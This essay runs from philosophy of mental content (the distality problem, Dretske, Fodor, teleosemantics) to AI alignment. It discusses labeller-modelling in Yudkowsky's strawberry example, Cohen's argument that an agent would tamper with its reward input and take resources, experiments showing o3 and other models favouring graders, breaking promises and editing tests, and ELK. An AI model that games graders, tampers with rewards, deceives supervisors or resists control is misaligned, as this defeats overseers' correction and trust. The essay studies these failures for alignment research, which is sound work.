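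- It equals what S carries, plus whatever D adds once we know S. D adds nothing, because it is connected to B only through S.
- It also equals what D carries, plus whatever S adds once we know D. This addition may be zero but cannot be negative.

So S carries at least as much information about B as D does, because I(S;B | D) is at least zero: I(S;B) = I(D;B) + I(S;B | D) ≥ I(D;B).

Suppose a dog is present half the time, and each step in the chain from dog to retinal state to thought goes wrong with probability 0.1. The retinal state and the thought then agree 90% of the time and share 0.53 bits, while the dog and the thought agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. If the dog and the retinal state always occurred together, both pairs would have the same figures, and the statistics could not distinguish the dog from the retinal state. Similarly, for a machine trained on human labels, the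 act of labelling is a nearer cause than the thing labelled.

The retinal state is also the more reliable trigger. The probability of the thought given a dog is an average of its probability with the retinal state (0.9) and without it (0.1), weighted by how often a dog produces that state. Here the average is 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82, and no weighting could raise it above 0.9.

In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián raise this difficulty for cognitive science theories in which a brain state represents whatever it depends on most strongly. Under these theories, activity in a brain area that responds to faces would represent earlier activity in the visual system, not faces.

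### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober asked whether some other statistical measure does better. They considered theories that use only a list of candidate meanings and the probabilities of those candidates and of the thought. Let b be a type of belief, and let B be the proposition that someone has a belief of that type. Two of the eight basic theories are:

- T5: b means X exactly when Pr(X | B) is higher than Pr(Y | B) for every other candidate Y.
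- T6: b means X exactly when Pr(B | X) is higher than Pr(B | Y) for every other candidate Y.

A theory counts as handling a problem if it gives the right answer for at least one set of probabilities that meets some modest conditions. For the distality problem, each cause must raise the probability of everything later in the chain and must affect later links only through the ones in between. T3 and T4 are equivalent, which leaves seven distinct theories.

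| Theory | b means X if and only if | Handles disjunction | Handles distality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | X is certain given B | No | No |
| T2 | B is certain given X | Yes | No |
| T3/T4 | X and B raise each other's probability | Yes | No |
| T5 | X is the most probable candidate given B | No | Yes |
| T6 | X makes B more probable than any other candidate does | Yes | No |
| T7 | B raises the probability of X by the largest amount | Yes | No |
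| T8 | X raises the probability of B by the largest amount | Yes | No |

Joining two or more of the seven basic theories with "and" gives 120 hybrids, and joining them with "or" gives another 120. Roche and Sober prove that none of the basic theories or the 240 hybrids can handle both problems.

T5 can select the dog over the retinal state because it is biased toward common things. Suppose a dog is present 90% of the time and produces the retinal state half of that time, and nothing else produces that state. Suppose also that the thought always occurs when the retinal state does, and half the time when it doesn't. When the thought occurs, a dog is then present 93% of the time and the retinal state only 62% of the time. But the same bias makes T5 select "dog or fox" over "dog", because "dog or fox" is more common still. T6 selects "dog" if dogs trigger the thought 90% of the time and foxes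 10%, because "dog or fox" then triggers it at a rate in between. But T6 can't select the dog over the retinal state, because of the argument about averages.

One response Roche and Sober consider is to weaken the theories so that each gives only a sufficient condition for meaning X, or only a necessary one. Sufficient conditions can't rule out any candidate, and the versions with necessary conditions succeed and fail exactly where the originals do. Another response is to use the correlation coefficient or mutual information instead. Both fail on distality, mutual information because of the data-processing inequality.

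The remaining response, which they think has some promise, is to change the measure of how strongly B supports X. The measure Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)² can handle both problems. They don't recommend it, since there is no evident reason to square the probabilities, and it fails if dogs and foxes both make the thought more likely, as they presumably do. If the thought raises the probability of a dog from p to p′ and of a fox from q to q′, "dog" scores p′² − p². "Dog or fox" scores that plus (q′² − q²) + 2(p′q′ − pq), so it always scores higher.

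This is a good reason to look at what else might matter, such as how the thought developed or what it is for, though it does not rule out every statistical theory.

### Learning periods and dependent laws

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a state carries the information that a dog is present only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of a dog given that state is 1. A state that always met this condition could never misrepresent something else as a dog, so Dretske applied the condition only to a learning period. During this period, a teacher makes sure that only dogs cause the state. If a fox causes it later, the state still means "dog" and misrepresents the fox.

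Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. A fox would also have set off the thought during training if one had appeared, so perhaps the learner acquired a thought that means "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant "dog" would use one meaning to explain another. Training also doesn't rule out that the thought means the retinal state, because the teacher can show the learner a dog only through the learner's senses.

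The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Dretske's 1986 discussion of distality, which uses the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets point the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. When this happens, the magnets have either misrepresented where the oxygen-free mud is or correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing determines which description is right when a creature has only one way of detecting something. In his view, a creature definitely represents the distant thing only if it has several ways of detecting it and can learn new ones.

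Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends this answer with a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to use smell as well. Its snake signal can't mean any fixed list of stimuli, because the list can grow while the snake stays the same. The answer seems to imply that senses that work without learning have no definite far content. It also has a gap, because Garson describes the function of the rat's mechanism as responding to whatever stimuli it comes to use, which is still a description of near causes. To rule out that description as the signal's meaning, one would have to add that the rat learns to use those stimuli because they are signs of snakes.

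In Fodor's own theory, a thought means "dog" if it is a law that dogs cause it, and if anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if the other things didn't. This dependence must hold between the causal laws at a single time, not just reflect the order in which someone learned things. For example, foxes cause the thought because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs no longer caused it, foxes wouldn't either, but if people learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still cause it. So the thought means "dog" and not "dog or fox".

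The theory does much worse at explaining why a thought about dogs means dogs rather than a nearer cause, such as a retinal state. Suppose dogs set off the thought through just one retinal state. Dogs would stop setting it off if that state did, but the state would still set it off if dogs came to look different, so the dependence favours the retinal state. In reality, dogs set off the thought through many sights and sounds. No single law then supports all the others, so the theory gives the thought no meaning. Fodor offered two reasons why his theory does not make thoughts mean their near causes, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute both in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

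Things that nobody can tell apart pose a further difficulty. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one from causing a thought would also have stopped the other. Each causal link depends on the other, so the thought could mean neither. By the same reasoning, Oscar's thoughts about water in 1750 would not be about H₂O.

### What a response is for

Teleosemantics explains content by biological function. On the usual account, a trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve it. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a signal whose function is to occur when food is present can still occur when there is none.

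Frogs snap at small, dark, moving objects. Ruth Millikan considers the system that uses the frog's visual signal to trigger the tongue. This system spread because it fed frogs, which it did when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means that food is there, not that light has reached the eye or that the retina is in some state, because those conditions alone don't feed the frog.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu suggests that Millikan's theory can make a state mean something too remote. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state means there are no snorf in that direction.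 But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would happily join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. Millikan accepts this result and points out that nutritiousness is also invisible, yet a tortoise can presumably represent food.

David Papineau starts with desires, whose content he takes to be the effect that led selection or learning to favour them. He takes the content of a belief to be the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. Someone who wants food and goes to the fridge succeeds if there is food in it, not if their retina is in a certain state. But success also depends on gravity and oxygen, about which the person may have no beliefs. The desire for food also has a chain of effects, from eating to absorbing nutrients to survival, which again raises the question of which link is meant. Papineau replies that it is the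 most immediate effect specific to that desire, but philosophers disagree about whether this works.

Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system responds to. On her account, a signal means C if selection favoured the system for producing the signal in response to C. If selection also favoured responding to some nearer cause, responding to that cause must have been a means of responding to C, and not the reverse. The frog responds to light as a means of responding to the object, so its signal doesn't mean the light. The frog can't detect nutrition as such, so Neander concludes that its signal means "something small, dark and moving". The kimu's state means "red", which fits its behaviour better.

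Garson recounts Peter Schulte's counterexample to Neander's theory, in which an insect turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The toads respond to the potassium by responding to the colour, so on Neander's theory the signal is about potassium. But Neander wanted perception to represent visible features, not hidden ones.

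Theories that rest on evolutionary history also imply that an exact duplicate of a person, formed by an accidental collision of particles, would have no thoughts about anything. Many people find this absurd. Some defenders reply that this intuition about thought is no more reliable than the intuition, before modern chemistry, that water need not be H₂O.

### The same colour in different light

Schulte keeps Neander's idea of a function to respond, but picks out the far cause by perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a thing as the same while sensory input changes. An object one centimetre high may take up 2 degrees of a toad's visual field from a distance and 32 degrees close up, yet the same cells respond. The object is present each time, though no single retinal pattern is. One could still list every pattern and join them with "or", so Schulte adds that the content must be the most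 natural, or least disjunctive, of the signal's normal causes. He also requires it to be the nearest cause that passes this test, to exclude the potassium. Garson objects that the rule about naturalness is ad hoc.

Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* gives a harder case. A white surface stands beside a grey one that reflects half as much light. At first they send 6 and 3 units of light to the eye, and when the lighting dims they send 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system can recognise white both times by treating the brightest region as white. But both times the incoming light also has a brightest region, so the white surface is not the only thing present whenever the system responds. If a lamp casts 9 units on the grey surface while the white one gets 3, the grey sends 4.5 units and the white 3. The system then takes the grey surface for white, because it responds to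 whichever region is brightest, even when that region is not the white surface.

Schulte could answer that the colour of a surface is more natural than a relation between regions of light. Balthazar replies that colour depends on relations too, since a surface absorbs light whose energy matches the gap between two energy levels of its electrons. Real visual systems are far more complicated than this one, but Balthazar notes that leading models of colour constancy also rely on features of the incoming light.

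The difficulty is general, because a visual system has only incoming signals and its own internal state to work with. If S is whatever feature of the signals triggers its response, the data-processing inequality applies again. Perceptual constancy makes S more complicated but cannot remove it. We can exclude S as the link that is meant only by appealing to its complexity or to what the response is for.

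Purpose seems the better guide. If a mutation made the system use a different feature of the light that matched white surfaces more often, we would say it had become better at the same task. That makes sense only if the task concerned surfaces all along. But the kimu's response also had the purpose of avoiding snorf, so if we appeal to purpose, we still have to specify how far along the chain to go.

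## Why accurate prediction of labels favours the labeller

When a machine learns a concept from labels, training keeps whatever predicts the labels well. This tends to pull the concept towards the part of the causal chain closest to the labels, as Yudkowsky's strawberry example shows.

The machine's task is to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal, and a second person, the labeller, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Later the machine supplies the objects itself. It could buy a strawberry, but it could also get the same label by making a plastic one that fools the labeller or by building a small robot to press the button.

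Yudkowsky traces the chain from the farm to the strawberry, the pedestal, the labeller's eyes, her judgement and finally her finger on the button. Suppose that one day she slips on a banana peel and presses the button by accident while a scarf is on the pedestal. Facts about strawberries don't help to predict that press, and neither do facts about what she thinks a strawberry looks like, but the peel on the floor does. The argument has four premises:

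- The labels come at the end of a causal chain that runs through the strawberry and then the labeller.
- Training rewards a learner for predicting the labels, including the wrong ones.
- Some errors arise late in the chain, in the labeller's eyesight, judgement or footing.
- The learner is able to model those late causes.

The best predictor of the labels therefore describes the labeller and her button. A concept of what makes her press the button already covers the effect of strawberries, since they usually make her press it, while a concept of strawberries leaves out what happens between the strawberry and the label. The data-processing inequality gives this advantage to causes nearer the label, and training rewards it here. Concluding anything about what the machine will pursue requires the further assumption that its objective is whatever its best predictor describes.

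### What twenty mistakes cost

With a simplicity prior, we can work out when the labeller's mistakes matter. A hypothesis's score is the length of its program in bits plus −log₂ p bits for each label, where p is the probability it assigned to that label. The hypothesis with the lowest score is the most probable given the labels.

Suppose the labeller judges 1,000 objects and gets 20 wrong, each time for a recognisable reason. The hypothesis "strawberry with 2% noise" gives each correct label a probability of 0.98, which takes 0.029 bits to encode, and each wrong label a probability of 0.02, which takes 5.64 bits. Encoding all the labels therefore takes 980·0.029 + 20·5.64, or about 141 bits. A model of the labeller that predicts every mistake needs no extra bits for the labels, so it gives a shorter total description if its program is less than 141 bits longer. With 10,000 labels and the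 same error rate, that limit rises to about 1,414 bits.

If the model of the labeller is 100 bits longer than the strawberry hypothesis, it leads by 41 bits after 1,000 labels, which is odds of about two trillion to one. If it is 500 bits longer, the strawberry hypothesis is still far ahead after 1,000 labels and loses its lead after about 3,500. The model doesn't have to predict the mistakes perfectly. Suppose there was a peel on the floor in 40 of the 1,000 trials and she slipped in half of them. A hypothesis that gives even odds in those 40 trials needs 40 bits to encode the labels, about 101 fewer than the strawberry hypothesis.

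That last hypothesis amounts to "a strawberry, or sometimes a banana peel in the control room", which is hardly a model of the labeller. When she makes only one kind of mistake, a patch like this is the simplest way to predict it. A full model of her becomes simpler once she makes many kinds, because it replaces a long list of patches. But even the patch is a bad objective, since a machine could pursue it by dropping banana peels.

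### Four objections

A simplicity prior at first favours the concept the designer wants, because a strawberry is simpler than a strawberry plus a person's psychology. But the penalty for complexity depends only on the length a concept adds to everything else the learner has to represent. An image classifier with no model of people would have to build a model of the labeller from scratch. A machine that already predicts people's behaviour for other reasons has most of that model, so specifying the labeller's judgement might take only 30 more bits. About 210 labels would then be enough to cancel the simpler concept's advantage.

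Another suggestion is to clean up the labels. If only 2 labels in 1,000 are wrong, predicting the errors saves about 21 bits per 1,000 labels, so it takes about 6,800 labels to save 141 bits. If none are wrong, both hypotheses predict the labels equally well and the simpler one keeps its lead. Clean labels increase that lead only if they include cases where the labeller would have been fooled and someone corrected her. Only regular errors do harm, such as labelling a plastic strawberry as real when it is convincing enough to fool any labeller, because errors that nobody could predict add the same number of bits under both hypotheses.

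A concept that the learner acquires early might also persist. If training stops after 1,000 labels and the model of the labeller is 500 bits longer, an ideal learner will still have the strawberry concept, and the designer can freeze it. Yudkowsky worries that, without freezing, the machine may learn about strawberries during development and come to understand the labeller's psychology only later, when it is much more capable. The change of concept would then first appear at the worst time. Freezing prevents this, but it also prevents later labels from correcting a concept that was wrong from the start.

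The remaining objection is that real networks are not ideal learners. Training changes a network's weights gradually and may not find the best available predictor, just as the orbit networks predicted positions almost perfectly without finding Newton's law. *Reward Function Design* describes a related gap in actor-critic systems, a common design for machines that learn from reward. These systems generally judge a complex plan by a learned estimate of its value rather than by the true reward. Training makes the estimate match the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in unfamiliar ones. A machine could therefore continue to value strawberries even after a better predictor of the button became available.

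*Reward button alignment* gives a reason to expect the opposite when the button is in plain view. A press is conspicuous and reliably comes just before the reward, so a network can learn to aim for it much more easily than for something abstract, such as being helpful. Together these points make the conclusion less certain, but they aren't reassuring, because a network that fails to find the best predictor may have learned about strawberries, buttons, or small red things.

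### Why the machine's own experiments don't help

A machine that can act might try to settle the question by experiment, which requires a case where the hypotheses disagree, such as pressing the button while the pedestal is empty. The label comes out positive because pressing the button makes it positive. Under "strawberry with 2% noise", each such result takes 5.64 bits to encode, so 25 presses count against the strawberry as heavily as the mistakes in all 1,000 training labels.

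Other experiments give similar results. Putting a plastic strawberry on the pedestal suggests that the labels depend on the labeller's judgement rather than on the strawberry, and pressing the button without the labeller knowing suggests that they depend on the button rather than on her judgement. These experiments are good for finding out what causes a label, but they can't reveal what the designer wanted the labels to indicate, because the machine's interference breaks the link between the label and what it was supposed to indicate.

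### The number on the box

The strawberry argument depends partly on the labeller's mistakes, but the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne works even if the labeller makes none. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain it with a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display. A reinforcement learning agent receives the number in the image as its reward and picks its actions to maximise that reward.

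So far every reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can find out which one determines the reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

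1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. There is some way for it to gain lasting control over what the camera sees.
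6. It would beat the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

The first four lead to the experiment with the paper. The other two lead to Cohen's more alarming conclusion, that the agent would take over whatever resources it could to protect its camera.

The experiment is worth running if q·g·T is greater than c, where q is the probability the agent gives the camera hypothesis, g is the extra reward per step it could earn if it knew that hypothesis was true, T is the number of future steps it cares about, and c is the reward it loses by running the experiment. With q = 0.01, g = 0.1 and c = 5, an agent that cares about the next million steps expects to gain 1,000 and runs the experiment, while one that cares about only the next five steps expects to gain 0.005 and doesn't.

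Assumption 4 therefore fails for sufficiently short-sighted agents, as Cohen accepts. Assumption 3 can fail too. If q is one in a billion, even a million steps are worth only 0.0001. Cohen thinks Assumption 3 fails in this way for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on Earth evaluates the games and somebody could tamper with it. The difference in simplicity is smaller for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers. Cohen and colleagues also discuss short-sightedness, imitating people and avoiding risk as remedies, but have concerns about all three.

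One of the interviewers asks whether training could include some trials with the paper, marked as not counting. Cohen replies that the mark has to reach the agent, perhaps through another button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is a little longer and fits the data just as well. Cohen thinks that enough such complications might make the hypothesis too implausible to consider, and would like to see research on this. The approach seems fragile, because each complication adds only some bits to the camera hypothesis, while one successful test rules out the box hypothesis entirely.

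Another reply, which the interviewers take from Alex Turner, is that a trained agent doesn't want reward. Training uses reward to select among agents, as a breeder selects dogs, and the dogs need not know the breeder's criteria. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This answer is persuasive for agents that must work out new goals as they go, but much less so for an agent that finished learning its task before deployment.

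The interviewers also ask why the agent would stop at the camera, when the memory cell that stores the reward comes later in the chain. Cohen says that an agent could set the cell to its maximum, but would then have to stop people from switching the computer off, so it would seek control of its surroundings either way. The argument implies that the agent will settle on some late link in the chain, but doesn't establish which one.

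### Evidence from trained models

Language models provide some evidence about which link a machine follows. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

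The researchers train one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages that describe a grader with one preference and users with the opposite preference. For example, the grader favours list comprehensions and users favour for-loops, two ways to build a list in Python. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, and give both copies ordinary coding tasks. The grader gap is the share of comprehensions written by the copy whose documents describe a grader that favours them, minus the share written by the other copy. The documents include opposing user preferences because a model trained only on descriptions of the grader's preference may treat it as the users' preference too. In early trials without this opposition, the method couldn't identify whose preferences a model had learned to satisfy.

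The method was tested on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target each time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, which may explain part of this.

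The main experiment used four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during training whether the grader was set against the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others.

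In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The invented documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
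|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The pattern also appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports. The researchers also examined two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. On list comprehensions, the grader gap averaged over the grader's three opponents was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

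These effects are large, and flaws in the invented documents can't easily explain the contrast between early and late snapshots, since both were trained on the same documents. But the trend comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Nor can the experiment identify exactly what the models aim for, because the grader's preference and the reward go together in the documents. A model that aims for the grader's approval would behave like one that aims for a high reward, or like one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

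Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other developers' models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others. When researchers altered the model's activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which shows that the model uses the representation. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

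### Restricting the learned concept

One remedy Yudkowsky considers for the strawberry case is conservatism, which would make the machine achieve its goal in ways as similar as possible to the positive examples. If every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, the machine would go to that supermarket. This keeps it in circumstances where the strawberry, the labeller's judgement and the button all coincide, so it matters less which of them it has learned. However, the machine can't find a better way to get strawberries. The designer also has to define similarity carefully, because a good plastic strawberry looks very much like a real one.

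The machine could instead ask which concept the designer meant. It would have to describe the alternatives in words, or describe a hypothetical case in detail, because a real plastic strawberry would fool the labeller again. If she knows from the description that the object is plastic, she can say that it doesn't count, and one such answer can distinguish hypotheses that fit a thousand clean labels equally well. But her answer is still a signal from her, so a machine whose objective is already to get positive signals has a reason to influence what she says.

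A more direct remedy is to limit what the concept may contain. The designer could require a simple relation between the object and the label, and forbid any route through the learner's model of the labeller. The learner would then have to accept the 141 bits in the calculation as noise. A cap on the concept's length isn't enough if the world model already contains the labeller, because a reference to her would be short. A ban on referring to her isn't enough either, because, as Yudkowsky points out, the learner could use very complicated properties of the object that amount to a hidden model of how she reacts to it. The two restrictions look more promising together, since a hidden model of a person should be long. Yudkowsky suggests testing such ideas in a small simulation where the labeller makes regular mistakes and the learner can press the button itself.

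### Treating labels as evidence

Another approach keeps the labels but changes how the machine uses them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed external reference semantics, in which a machine treats its goals as hypotheses about a target outside itself. If a machine is certain that its goals are G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to delete G3, it has a reason to resist, because it predicts that a future version without G3 will achieve only two of the three. If it is unsure whether G3 belongs to the target, the programmers' wish to delete G3 is useful information about what the target is.

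Yudkowsky works through an example in which a machine tries to determine whether an action X is "Friendly", meaning roughly that it benefits people and doesn't harm them. The machine considers 100,000 possible worlds.

| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

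Before anyone speaks, the probability that X is Friendly is 90%. If the programmer says X is Friendly, the probability rises to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer says nothing, the probability rises to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about harmful actions.

These figures apply only when the programmer's beliefs cause the statement. If the machine types "X is Friendly" itself, that is an intervention, so the probability should stay at 90%. A machine that reasons this way gains nothing by pressing its own button. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* makes a similar idea precise. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment, and unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds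 if the set of possible environments is large enough.

But a process can be uninfluenceable and still have the wrong target. How the labeller would have judged each object last year is a fact about the environment that the machine can't change, but she would sometimes have mistaken plastic for fruit. The table has a similar weakness, because the designer has to supply the link between what programmers say and what is Friendly. If the machine can revise that link to fit their statements better, it may conclude that "Friendly" means whatever programmers call Friendly, since that definition also predicts their mistakes. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that in a carelessly designed system the goals would become "mere proxies for whichever events or signals can adjust the supergoals".

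The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a related separation for systems that learn from text. The system should represent "someone said it" and "it is true" as different claims, and treat the first as an observation that the second may help explain. Such a system could assign a probability near 1 to the labeller pressing the button for a plastic strawberry, and an equally high probability to there being no strawberry. It could then use her mistakes to improve its model of her without changing what it counts as a strawberry.

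This removes the pressure that produced the 141-bit penalty, because the system no longer has to use its account of the labels as its account of the fruit. The difficulty is now with the second kind of claim, since training needs some examples of statements that are true and not merely said. People have to choose those examples, and if they share a mistake, the system could learn that "true" means "what careful people would accept". Examples that can be checked independently, such as mathematical proofs, reduce this risk, but it isn't obvious that what the system learns from them will carry over to strawberries.

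### Asking what the machine knows

A machine that models the labeller well enough to predict her mistakes usually has to keep track of the facts she is mistaken about. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to extract those facts from the machine. They imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the model may represent the tampering internally even though the video it predicts looks fine.

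The proposal is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the model's internal state. Suppose the machine guards a diamond, and people label the answers to "Is the diamond still there?" in cases they can understand. The reporter could become a direct translator, which answers according to what the model represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would say. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

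The direct translator and the human simulator both score perfectly on training cases that people judge correctly, so, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, those cases don't favour either one. If people get some of the training cases wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it also predicts their mistakes, as the model of the labeller did in the strawberry example. ARC describes the core difficulty as mapping between the machine's model of the world and a person's. If the machine's model uses very unfamiliar concepts, translating it may take a longer program than imitating a person, and a simplicity prior then favours the human simulator from the start.

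ARC later held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes. A human simulator depends only on what a person would see, so it should give the same answer for two internal states that lead to the same video, whereas a direct translator can answer differently. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, picks one at random and answers as if it were real. Its answers vary with the internal state but carry no information about the diamond. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this reporter is also simpler and faster than the direct translator, so penalties for length or computing time don't exclude it.

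Researchers have since had some success at extracting facts that models don't state. Højmark and colleagues review evidence in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This shows that a model's internal state can reveal more than its answers, but it is weaker evidence about ARC's problem, which concerns facts that people cannot check for themselves. A monitor that is right wherever people can check it might still match their judgement rather than the truth where they can't.

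## Objectives defined over the variables of a world model

A machine that represents the diamond separately from the video could have an objective about the diamond. That objective would take as input a variable in the machine's world model, instead of a label or a reward that arrives later. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, compared such designs in two posts on "stable pointers to value". The second, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), sorts them into categories.

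A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward R it will receive and chooses the action a with the highest expected reward, E[R | a]. An observation-utility agent predicts the state of the world S and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[U(S) | a]. The utility function U assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, and the agent uses the U it has when it chooses.

Suppose a reinforcement learner and an observation-utility agent each have to put a strawberry on a pedestal. Buying one succeeds 95% of the time, while reprogramming the component that computes the score to always output 1 succeeds 99% of the time. The reinforcement learner reprograms the component because that is more likely to produce a score of 1. The observation-utility agent compares the options using its present U, not the altered component's later output. It predicts that reprogramming would leave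 the pedestal empty, which U scores as 0, so it buys a strawberry.

Demski calls the temptation to seize the reward the "easy problem" of wireheading. The term "wireheading" comes from the idea of stimulating a brain's pleasure centre through a wire. The hard problem is that U still has to define what people want. If U scores outcomes by how much the user likes them, the agent can raise the score by changing what the user likes. The design also does not correct a badly chosen U. If U takes the box's display as its input, the agent will turn the display to 16 by hand.

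An approval-directed agent avoids some of this by choosing each action by how highly a person would rate it, without planning to raise later ratings. But the designer has to trust a learned model of the person's ratings, and the agent may be less capable than one that plans ahead.

### Classifying states of the model

Demski uses building bridges as an example of an objective about the outside world. A classifier of camera images will accept a film of a bridge. The designer can add a negative example with a television in front of the camera, but can't foresee every way to fool the classifier, especially if the rest of the machine keeps learning.

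In model-utility learning, the machine first learns a world model only by trying to predict well. A separate classifier then learns from labelled examples which states of that model count as building a bridge. A film of a bridge doesn't put a bridge over the river in the model, so the classifier should reject the film for that reason, even if the examples included no such trick. If the machine later replaces its model of physics, the designer can refit the classifier to the same examples.

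The world model also contains the people who labelled the examples. "A situation that people recorded for this machine and labelled as a bridge" fits the examples at least as well as "a bridge" does. With perfect labels the two hypotheses tie, as in the strawberry case, and more examples can't break the tie because each one is also recorded and labelled. A reader of the post compared this to a machine that learns the piano in a green room and concludes that the green room is part of the task. The designer could move the piano to a blue room, but can't remove the labelling from labelled examples.

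A simplicity prior may still favour the bridge. Demski suggests that people judge the machine's hypotheses, for instance by classifying invented cases such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. As with the plastic strawberry, the machine would first have to describe these cases in terms that people understand.

### Values about things nobody observes

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) considers the person's world model as well as the machine's. It treats a person as an idealised agent who chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function u, whose inputs are mostly latent variables. People care about trees, friends and strangers, which they infer from light and sound, and they care how these things really are even if they never find out. For example, someone might pay to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a departing spacecraft, and would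 want it to be there even though they could never check.

Such a person never has to calculate u. If u is a sum f₁(Z₁) + f₂(Z₂) + … and an action affects only Z₃, she only has to compare values of f₃. So she can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. But if none of her choices affect the stranger, we can't infer from her choices that she cares.

In the case of the unseen genocide, suppose a machine maximises a person's estimate of u, and she gives a world −1,000 if it contains a genocide and 0 otherwise. Pictures of mass graves make her certain there was a genocide, and without them she puts the probability at 1%. Her estimate is −1,000 with the pictures and −10 without, so the machine gains 990 points by keeping them out of the news. Wentworth adds that the machine may conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported. Asking her to rank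 the machine's actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't solve the problem, because she would have to predict the consequences herself. Her model may not include some of them, just as a medieval farmer's didn't include genetic engineering.

The machine should therefore maximise u itself, but u takes its inputs from her model. The machine would inherit her errors if it planned with her model, but its own model may not contain those inputs. The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the machine's model, or in the world, correspond to her latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

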